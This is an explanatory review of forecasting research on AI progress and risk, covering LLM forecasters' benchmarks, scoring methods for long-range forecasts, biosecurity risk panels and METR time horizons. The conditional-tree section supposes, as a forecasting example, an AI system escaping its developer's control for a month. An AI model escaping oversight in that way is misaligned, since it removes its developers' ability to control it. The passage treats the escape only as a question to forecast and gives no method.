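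Six models could often recognise the right method but did badly on most of the other forecasting tasks. GPT-5.4, the strongest, chose the right method 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, it scored 49%, and no model scored above 53%. When the models proposed their own methods, these were often plausible but rarely resembled what researchers had done. The models' predicted dates were too late, with a median error of between four months and just over two years.

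The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. For each real advance, the researchers wrote a false version, often by raising a number slightly. One real advance was a material that blocked about 70 decibels of interference, and the figure was 75 in the false version. A sensible forecaster would give those two claims nearly the same probability and so get about half of such pairs right. When GPT-5.4 could search the web for what had happened, it still got only 60%, and the best model got 78%. So some errors came from misreading the questions or failing to find the answer, rather than from poor forecasting.

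The models may really be too cautious about dates, but CUSP would make even an unbiased forecaster look that way, because the researchers built its questions from published results, and every advance in it had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 had correctly judged how long each of a hundred possible advances was likely to take. The slow ones would never have entered the benchmark, and her forecasts for the fast ones would have looked too late.

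The models predicted the dates of advances in AI more accurately than those in other sciences. CUSP scores a date forecast as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months. An exact answer scores 1, an error of eight months about 0.45, and an error of 13 months about 0.27. The models averaged 0.46 for AI and between 0.19 and 0.29 for each of the other named fields. On yes-or-no questions about AI they scored 50%, no better than in other fields, but they scored 64% on the questions about AI benchmarks. That was their best result on any topic within AI, so it is probably partly luck.

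People did better than GPT-4o on 100 AI advances when both had the same background material. They got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5%, and also did better on methods and dates. The advances had already happened, and although the researchers told people to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered a result without realising it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this doesn't show that people would beat today's systems. None of the six models was a specialised LLM forecaster of the kind that leads ForecastBench.

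### Recorded forecasts of benchmark scores

Questions about the future avoid both of CUSP's problems, and Wu and colleagues also recorded some answers to these. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, was 79.6%. They asked six models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than all six had predicted. This fits the human record of underestimating benchmark scores, but it is a single question whose answer depended on the release of one model.

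The models also forecast the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The record for models using tools such as web search was 64.7% in April 2026.

| Model | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.5% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 71% | 75% | 75% |
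| GPT-OSS | 75% | 73% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 72% | 78% |

The paper came out before the first of these dates, so it doesn't score the forecasts. But GPT-OSS's forecast can't be right, because it predicted that the record would fall from 75% to 73%, and a record can't fall. DeepSeek R1 made the same mistake on the version of the test without tools, predicting 64% and then 62%.

DeepSeek R1 also gave contradictory forecasts on whether a fairly small model would reach high scores on three benchmarks by August 2025. Its answer was yes, with 70% confidence, but when asked for a date, its predicted date was July 2026. GLM-4.5 met the conditions in August 2025, so the first answer was right and the second was 11 months late. People who use LLMs to forecast AI should ask for the same forecast in several forms, because they can then spot contradictions like these before the question resolves.

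GPT-5.4's forecasts also imply a sharp slowdown. It forecast that the score would rise by about nine points in the first six months and four in each of the next two half-years. Some slowing in points is normal as a score approaches 100%, but the slowdown remains when measured in odds, which rise by 55% in the first half-year and then by 25% and 28%. Nobody had asked GPT-5.4 whether progress would slow, so the forecast may rest on an assumption about the pace of research that the model never stated or defended.

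### When more capable models forecast worse

If LLMs tend to expect slow progress, using a more capable model may not help. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that more capable models sometimes forecast worse. It tested up to 30 models on series that grow faster and faster but might suddenly change direction. The models gave five points on a range of possible values, including one with an estimated 90% chance of being higher than the result.

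The researchers scored these ranges with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. They calculated the rank correlation between each model's accuracy and its score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In the table, a positive number means more capable models tended to forecast better.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest forecasts | +0.67 |
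| Strategy game, longest forecasts | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a sudden fall | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| US influenza cases | +0.14 (not significant) |

In the two simulated series, the better models did worse only when a sudden fall followed accelerating growth rather than steady growth. This seems to be because they are better at spotting exponential growth and so extend it further. Their low estimates stayed about the same, but their high estimates rose enormously.

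The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew each trend had broken, which makes failures look more common than they would be in practice. The measles result is stronger because it covers 1,339 seasons across US states and territories, whether or not the outbreak was severe.

Recognising that growth might stop didn't always improve forecasts. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Telling models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

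Ordinary yes-or-no questions can fail to reveal this failure. More capable models did better on such questions about the same strategy games, with a correlation of +0.45. ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, so a system's rank there doesn't show whether its high estimates are reasonable.

### Is AI progress that kind of series?

Merrill and colleagues didn't test any measure of AI progress, but some measures fit their description. METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenues have both grown exponentially, and either trend could break if investment falls, companies pause training or current methods stop working. Benchmark percentages fit less well because they can't exceed 100%, which limits how much a forecast can overshoot.

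Suppose the record time horizon is 16 hours and two models forecast it a year ahead. Both give a 90% chance that it will exceed 20 hours. The first also gives a 90% chance that it will stay below 60 hours, while the second gives a 90% chance that it will stay below 400. If growth stalls and the record reaches only 24 hours, both score the same on the 20-hour question. The usual penalty for a 90% upper limit that turns out too high is 0.1 times the gap between the limit and the result, which is 3.6 for the first model and 37.6 for the second. If the record instead reaches 400 hours, the first model's limit is too low and the penalty is 0.9 times the gap, or 306. The second model's penalty is zero.

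So far, the second kind of surprise has caused more error in AI forecasts. A model that extended exponential growth aggressively would probably have predicted time horizons and revenue better than most people since 2024, so the study does not justify lowering forecasts of AI progress in general. It does give forecasters reason to check a capable model's high estimates, especially for several years ahead, and to ask what would have to remain true for growth to continue that long.

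The result also seems to conflict with CUSP, where models predicted that advances would come later than they did. The form of the question may explain the difference. Merrill and colleagues gave models bare numbers in most of their tests, which may have led the models to extend a curve. CUSP described advances in words, and GPT-5.4 sometimes reasoned that any one specific result was unlikely. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same model METR's data twice, once as unlabelled numbers and once as a question about AI. A large difference between the forecasts would show that the model has no consistent estimate of AI progress.

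### Why models may repeat people's mistakes

LLMs learn about AI mostly from what people have written, including years of forecasts that underestimated its progress. Developers then tune their forecasting systems on questions that have already resolved. Most of these questions are about subjects that usually change slowly, such as politics and economics, so the training rewards staying close to the base rate. This habit can make a system better at forecasting in general but worse at forecasting AI.

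A model's training data on AI are also out of date. If they end a year before the model makes a forecast, the best benchmark score they contain may be far below the current one. Searching the web helps only if the system finds the latest figure and uses it instead of the older one. The search may also return human forecasts, such as a panel's median or a market price, which reintroduce the same human errors.

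Astral Codex Ten asks whether the cause of the past misses also affects AI forecasters' predictions about AI in general, but gives no evidence that it does. If it does, pooling human and machine forecasts would help less for AI than in other fields.

Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that asking the model to assume faster progress, an obvious remedy, just makes it raise its estimates without working out what would follow. Alexander's article reports no experiment behind this claim.

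Faster AI progress wouldn't raise every quantity being forecast. If AI systems took over much of the work of running experiments, benchmark scores would rise sooner, but AI companies might hire fewer junior researchers. The number of experiments might also grow much faster than the supply of chips, making the wait for chips the main delay. A good forecaster would account for these effects by raising some estimates and lowering others. A model that raises every estimate has learned which answers sound like a belief in fast progress, and its forecasts are little help in understanding what a world with fast progress would be like.

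Training on results instead of human opinions is more promising for single experiments, as Wen and colleagues found. There are thousands of experiments to learn from, and new ones finish every day. Benchmark records offer far fewer examples, and many reflect the same few model releases. There is almost nothing to train on for predicting changes in the pace of research. A system could become excellent at choosing experiments and still be no better than its developers at predicting how fast AI will improve over the next five years.

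## How to judge forecasts that cannot be checked for decades

A forecast of AI's effects in 2050 can't be given a Brier score until 2050. A forecaster's good short-run record doesn't settle whether to trust the forecast, because short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. The remaining evidence is how well people have forecast decades ahead in the past and how well the forecaster does on substitute tests that can be scored sooner.

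### Expert forecasts checked after 25 years

The best direct evidence comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 had made in 1997. One set of forecasts covered how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. Another set, from 1997 only, covered whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. By 2022 the researchers could score both sets.

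Some of the forecasters were experts on nuclear weapons or border disputes, and the rest were highly educated generalists. The table compares their Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two simple rules. The "no change" rule gives every event a 0% chance. The "base rate" rule gives every event a probability equal to how often such events turned out to happen, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

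| Questions | Years ahead | Experts | Generalists | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The nuclear experts did well even at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the experts were no better than the generalists, and both groups' advantage over the base rate fell from about a third at 5 years to about an eighth at 25.

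The scores can look better than they are because these events are rare. Sempere says the forecasters' score of 0.07 on the nuclear questions at 25 years "isn't terrible". It is far better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but closer to the 0.12 from predicting that no country would go nuclear.

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most when they were forecasting 25 years ahead. A more complicated rule, designed to combine different people's information, did best at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse than a plain average at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people's specialised knowledge no longer helped at that range, so most of their disagreement was noise.

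The study is small, and its nuclear result depends on just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical tests treat 126 comparisons as independent, but these are 42 questions at three horizons each, and a country that acquires nuclear weapons within ten years has also done so within 25. The evidence that experts did better is therefore weaker than the published p-values suggest. The forecasters also spent only about a minute per country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, so they could not give a probability such as 2%. They answered 0% in 65% of cases.

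The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, which AI does not, and they acknowledge that the period was calm. The nuclear experts could ask a few questions known to be relevant, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and whether it felt threatened. People forecasting what AI will be like in 2050 don't know which questions are relevant in that way. So the study is good evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but weak evidence that they can do it for AI.

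The study also shows how much a forecaster's reputation can depend on one event. In 1997 the forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. The experts gave 5% for the next ten years and the generalists 13%. No one used them, so the experts had the better (lower) Brier score over the 10- and 25-year questions, at 0.01 compared with 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. The researchers can't tell which group was closer to the true risk, because they can observe only one outcome.

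The experts had a better record than the generalists, but favoring their forecasts would have made little difference over the longest periods, because the two groups nearly agreed. For the hundred years to 2097, the experts put the chance of nuclear use at 40% and the generalists at 42%.

### Why older forecasts are hard to score

People have made long-range forecasts for decades. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for large collections of those made at least ten years ahead. He found a few studies and commissioned another, but learned little from any of them.

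Many of the forecasts were too vague. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to judge, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 isn't, because it gives no accuracy threshold for "reliable". Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count.

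Some precise forecasts were also hard to check. One predicted that 400 cities would have over a million people in 2000, but the two sources researchers found had no figures for that year. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but very overconfident if they were 90% confident.

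Without a benchmark, we also cannot tell a skilled forecaster from one who chose easy questions. The forecasters had little reason to be careful, because the organisers of even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked whether the forecasts came true.

Today's forecasts about AI avoid some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about artificial general intelligence has a definition, a deadline and a probability. But the choice of definition matters a great deal, and one of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, though this costs more and is dull for the forecasters.

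Better records will help people in 2050 judge today's forecasts, but anyone who has to decide now how far to trust them needs another test.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and pay each person for getting close to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to be skilled and to try hard, her best guess of their median is her best guess of the truth.

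*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how rewarding agreement can go wrong. Three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could build a serious model and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. Once all three settle on any one of these answers, none of them gains by changing alone.

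The researchers' solution is to include at least one person who is known to always do the work. If careful work also leads everyone to the same answer, the other two have to do it too.

But careful work doesn't lead everyone to the same answer about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, neither specialists nor superforecasters had changed the other group's forecasts much. A participant paid to match the specialists would therefore give a higher risk than one paid to match the superforecasters, whatever either believed.

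The method can also penalize someone for being right. Suppose both teams put the chance of an AI disaster at 5%, and one member has good evidence that it is 20%. Her penalty is the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median, so it is (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225 if she says 20% and zero if she says 5%. Under ordinary Brier scoring, she would do best by saying 20%.

Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private information rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument works for articles, but an employee of an AI company may know about an unreleased system that nobody on the other team could discover, and she would be paid to ignore it in her forecast.

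In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, on topics including the weather, COVID-19 and share prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, one competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy.

The median errors, on a scale where lower is better, were −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. When the researchers scored people's whole range of estimates, Brier scoring did somewhat better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 compared with −0.51). So reciprocal scoring motivates people nearly as well as real outcomes do. But everyone could look up recent figures for these questions, so the truth was an obvious answer to agree on. The trial can't show what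 people would agree on when the evidence is thin.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19, including deaths under various policies. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

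The 2020 figure was within the range the forecasters had thought plausible, and other forecasts that summer were similar, so reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error. But it did not reveal the error either, because the teams agreed on forecasts that were too low. Forecasters have often collectively underestimated progress on AI benchmarks too.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using such scores alongside ordinary ones to judge people's questions and explanations as well as their forecasts. They concede that the gains may be limited to the next one to five years.

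A related method, proxy scoring, is meant to find skilled forecasters sooner. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that telling skill from luck takes about 100 resolved questions, a number the Good Judgment Project took nine months to reach. A proxy score needs no resolved questions, but it has the same weakness when the crowd is wrong.

### Testing whether the probabilities fit together

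Some errors in a long-range forecast can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will take over most research by 2030, and a 25% chance that it will do so by 2035. These can't both be right, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035.

One way to measure the mistake is by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030 but a 25% chance of happening by 2035, and she trades contracts at those probabilities that pay $1 if the event happens by the given year. A trader sells her the 2030 contract for 30 cents and buys the 2035 contract from her for 25 cents, which leaves him 5 cents ahead. If the event happens by 2030, the two $1 payments cancel. If it happens between 2030 and 2035, he gains another dollar. If it doesn't happen by 2035, neither contract pays. He makes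 at least 5 cents in every case.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues generated sets of logically related questions, put them to LLM forecasters, and measured how far the answers contradicted each other. Systems with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores, which makes consistency a useful early sign of skill. But the researchers could measure this relationship only on questions that had already resolved, and it may not hold for questions about 2050.

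Consistency can't replace accuracy, because there are many ways to make contradictory answers consistent. The forecaster above could raise her 2035 figure to 30%, lower her 2030 figure to 25%, or move both to 27.5%. The last option changes her answers least, but it implies that the event can't happen between 2030 and 2035, which she surely doesn't believe.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to repair inconsistent forecasts better by using the reasoning behind each one. For each question on ForecastBench, an LLM wrote several related ones, such as the opposite question, a full set of alternatives, and stricter or looser versions of the same event. A system built on GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately. The researchers then trained a small model to read all the forecasts in a set, and the reasoning behind them, and revise them together.

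They tested it on 1,587 questions ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. Revising the forecasts lowered their Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares this with other ways of revising the forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Alternatives that don't add up to 100% | Probabilities in an impossible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
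| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| LLM without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The untrained LLM removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, so a perfectly consistent set of forecasts can be less accurate than a contradictory one. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. But averaging ten forecasts gave about 70% of the full improvement, so much of the benefit might come from doing more forecasting rather than from resolving contradictions.

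Yuan and colleagues trained their model partly on real outcomes, which don't exist yet for long-range questions. Someone could train it on questions that resolve within months and then use it on forecasts for 2050. The forecasts would probably become more consistent, but nobody would know whether they had become more accurate.

Checks on human forecasters often concern how risk builds up over time. If an event has a steady chance f of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

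1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In the 25-year study, most people who started at 10% or more gave lower long-run forecasts than this formula implies. Tetlock and colleagues say that the more accurate forecasters also followed the formula more closely, but their regression found no significant link between expertise and following it. For AI, departing from the formula may not be a mistake, because the chance of a catastrophe could be far higher in the 2030s than now, or could fall if people learn to control the systems.

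### Finding near-term events that should change a forecast

Two people can give the same probability for opposite reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007 at 18%. The first gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The second gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. If the regime survives, the first should raise their forecast to 90% and the second to 20%.

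To build a conditional tree, forecasters start with a distant outcome and look for earlier events that would change its probability. They then make conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Each branch of the tree is a possible answer to an earlier question.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will escape its developer's control for a month. If that happens, she will raise her catastrophe forecast to 15%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 2.5%. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.

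The value of the question is how much she expects the answer to change her forecast. One measure is the average squared change, which is also how much she expects the answer to improve her eventual Brier score:

0.2 × (0.15 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.05)² = 0.0025

By comparison, suppose she gives even odds on whether a certain benchmark score will pass 90% by 2030, and the answer would move her long-term forecast only from 5% to 5.5% or 4.5%. The value of that question is 0.000025, a hundred times less. It may still attract more forecasters, because it is easy to write and will certainly resolve.

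The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on AI risk, and turned their responses into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would affect the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

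That large difference comes from the beliefs of only eight people. They judged how informative each question was by how much they expected its answer to change their own minds. If they are wrong about what leads to extinction, a question can score highly even though its answer doesn't help estimate the risk.

A tree also leaves its most important part unchecked. In 2030, people will be able to say whether the 20% forecast of an escape was reasonable, but not whether 15% was the right chance of catastrophe after an escape. The method can still stop people from explaining away whatever happens, because they have already written down how much each answer should change their views. Four months of argument didn't help resolve the dispute between specialists and superforecasters, but the method might help by finding an event that both groups agree would settle part of it.

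### Simulated worlds

Long-range forecasts can be tested quickly in a computer game, which can simulate a century in an afternoon. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark uses Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build empires. AI players start a game, then the software pauses it at some turn and writes a report on the state of the world. An LLM reads the report and forecasts what will happen later, such as whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. The software then runs the game to the end and scores the forecasts.

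The games are new, so no model can have seen their results in training. They still contain wars and sudden collapses, which real-world forecasters also have to allow for.

Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse on the longest forecasts in these games, but this depended on what the models were forecasting. More capable models did worse on all four quantities that often fall (money, territory, population and number of cities) and better on the two that rarely or never fall (number of technologies and overall score). A record benchmark score is like the number of technologies, since it can't fall. AI companies' revenue and investment can fall, so they are more like money in the games. A test in Freeciv might therefore give more reason to doubt a system's long-range forecasts of investment than its forecasts of benchmarks.

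Simulations also let researchers estimate the true probability of an event, which no historical test can do. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 was 5%, and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. In a game, researchers can reload a saved position a thousand times. If an empire collapses in 20 of those runs, the true chance is about 2%, give or take a percentage point, and a forecaster who said 0.1% was wrong even if the empire survived in the original game. Researchers can also change one thing in the saved position and see what difference it makes.

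Games are a limited test because they have fixed rules that models can learn. Nothing can happen in Freeciv that its programmers didn't allow for, while much of the uncertainty about AI concerns developments that nobody has thought of. If a system gives a 0.1% chance to events that happen in 2% of games, that is a good reason to distrust its forecasts of rare disasters. But passing the test only shows that a system can handle rare events of a familiar kind.

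### Models trained only on old text

Researchers could train a new LLM only on text written up to 1930, have it forecast the next fifty years, and score the forecasts the same day. Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't work, because its training data includes what happened afterward.

A few such models exist. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues trained a series of small models, each on text available up to a particular year. They used the models to predict share returns from the news. This task requires a model without hindsight, but the predictions cover only the next day. Historians and economists at the University of Zurich have worked on Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text ends in years from 1913 to 1946, mainly to explore how people of the time saw the world. Neither project set out to measure forecasting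 skill over decades.

Researchers could learn a lot about forecasting technology from such a test. They could ask a model with a 1913 cutoff how fast aircraft would fly in 1938, and compare its answer with an extrapolation of the trend up to 1913. They could also ask it about unprecedented things, such as a bomb that destroys a city. That question would hint at the answer, since people in 1913 had little reason to ask it, so researchers would have to mix it with questions about equally strange possibilities that never came true.

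The models will also be weaker than current systems, because far less text survives from before 1930 than is on the web today, so their bad forecasts may only reflect that weakness. Later editions and wrongly dated documents can leak information about later events into the training data. And because all the questions would share one history, their outcomes would not be independent. A model that happened to predict a world war in 1914 would score very well on hundreds of questions about trade, borders and deaths.

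### Which tests suit people and which suit AI systems

For human panels, reciprocal scoring and conditional trees are the most practical methods. Reciprocal scoring suits them because panelists have reputations to protect and organisers can keep teams apart, which gives panelists a reason to look for the truth instead of an easy point of agreement. Conditional trees suit them because people can explain what would change their minds. People can't be tested fairly on the last fifty years because they already know what happened, and few would take part in hundreds of simulated games.

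An LLM can answer thousands of related questions without remembering its earlier answers, so consistency checks and simulations are easy to run and hard to fake unless someone has trained the system to pass them. In one study, a small model trained on short-range questions also became more consistent in its long-range forecasts. Reciprocal scoring suits LLMs badly because they learn from much of the same text. Two of them might agree on a long-range forecast simply because both were trained on the same people's opinions.

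Before a survey closes, an LLM could also check each panelist's answers for contradictions and send back any contradictory answers with a short explanation. The panel could decide which near-term events matter, since LLMs have shown less skill at this.

No combination of these tests can validate a forecast about an unprecedented event. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI permanently disempowers people at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. Both can give consistent probabilities, agree with the median of like-minded colleagues and do equally well in Freeciv. The tests can show when a forecaster contradicts herself or mishandles rare events in a game. A conditional tree can also narrow the disagreement as its near-term questions resolve, but much of the hundredfold gap could remain.

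The choice of scoring rule affects how seriously forecasters take unlikely disasters. If the disaster happens, the Brier score is 0.998 for a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance and 0.81 for one who gave it 10%, a modest difference for such different warnings. Tetlock and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score, −ln(p), for catastrophes. It gives the two forecasters penalties of 6.9 and 2.3, and the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. However, as Sempere observes of AI questions in general, a reward is worth little to a forecaster if the event transforms the world before anyone can pay it.

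## Forecasts tied to AI policy decisions

Governments and AI companies have to choose safeguards before anyone can score the forecasts that informed their choice. A forecast helps them most if it estimates how much each safeguard would reduce the risk and identifies something people can measure now. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do both in a 2025 study of whether LLMs could help people make biological weapons.

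### What LLMs might add to biological risk

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached a given level of ability by early 2026. In one, an LLM matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert thought the risk would then be 1.5%, and the generalists' forecasts were similar.

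Most participants didn't expect an LLM to match the virologists until after 2030. As *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains, the panel's high risk estimate prompted the researchers to check whether one already could. They worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most of the panel expected.

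The result's implications for the risk are less clear. An expert who had put the risk at 1.5% in this scenario should presumably have moved to about 1.5% on hearing the news, but might also have decided, because a model passed the test early, that the test was a poor measure of danger.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later randomized trial that tested how much LLMs helped people in practice. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use LLMs from the summer of 2025. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

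| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to five of 76 people without LLMs and four of 77 with them. The 95% interval for the effect of LLMs runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the forecasters' 27%, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. The superforecasters came closest, although they had done worse than experts at predicting AI benchmarks. With groups this small, the differences between them could be due to chance.

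Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. LLMs had matched experts on a written test years earlier than forecasters expected, but then helped novices in the laboratory less than expected.

The second panel's 0.3% estimate from before the trial's results equals the first panel's baseline, even though o3 had already matched the virologists. The second survey also used a slightly broader definition, which included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The panels had different members, and some in the second may not have heard about o3. Still, if a government had planned to act once a panel's estimate passed 1%, the o3 result would not have triggered any action.

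Parry and colleagues also asked how a future trial should change the forecast. If 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without them, the median forecast of the risk would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters thought this result unlikely, as they expected 7% to succeed with LLMs in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Repeating the trial with current models would test those predictions, and policymakers would already know how much the forecasters thought the result should change the risk forecast.

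A quantitative model can also turn test results into a risk estimate. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used one to estimate a risk of 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the figures. They are close to the first panel's range, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey.

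The first panel was optimistic about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Both figures are expert judgments, and neither the o3 test nor the Active Site trial measured how well these safeguards work.

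### When will AI complete eight-hour tasks?

There is more data on METR's time horizon than on biological risk, so it is easier to see what people and machines would each contribute to a forecast of it. Suppose a labour ministry wants some warning before AI can do a day's work on a software project, so it asks when the record 80% time horizon will reach eight hours.

The ministry would be forecasting an early sign of automation. AI with an eight-hour horizon might still be unable to do a typical employee's daily work, which is messier than METR's tasks.

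On May 8, 2026, the record time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours takes about 1.37 doublings (log₂(480/186)). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that they may have doubled every four months in 2024. The table uses doubling times of seven months and 4.2 months, a recent estimate, and compares the results with the median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey.

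| Forecast | When the 80% horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4.2 months | End of October 2026 |
| Doubling every 7 months | Late February 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 |
| Experts | 2030 |
| Public | 2037 |

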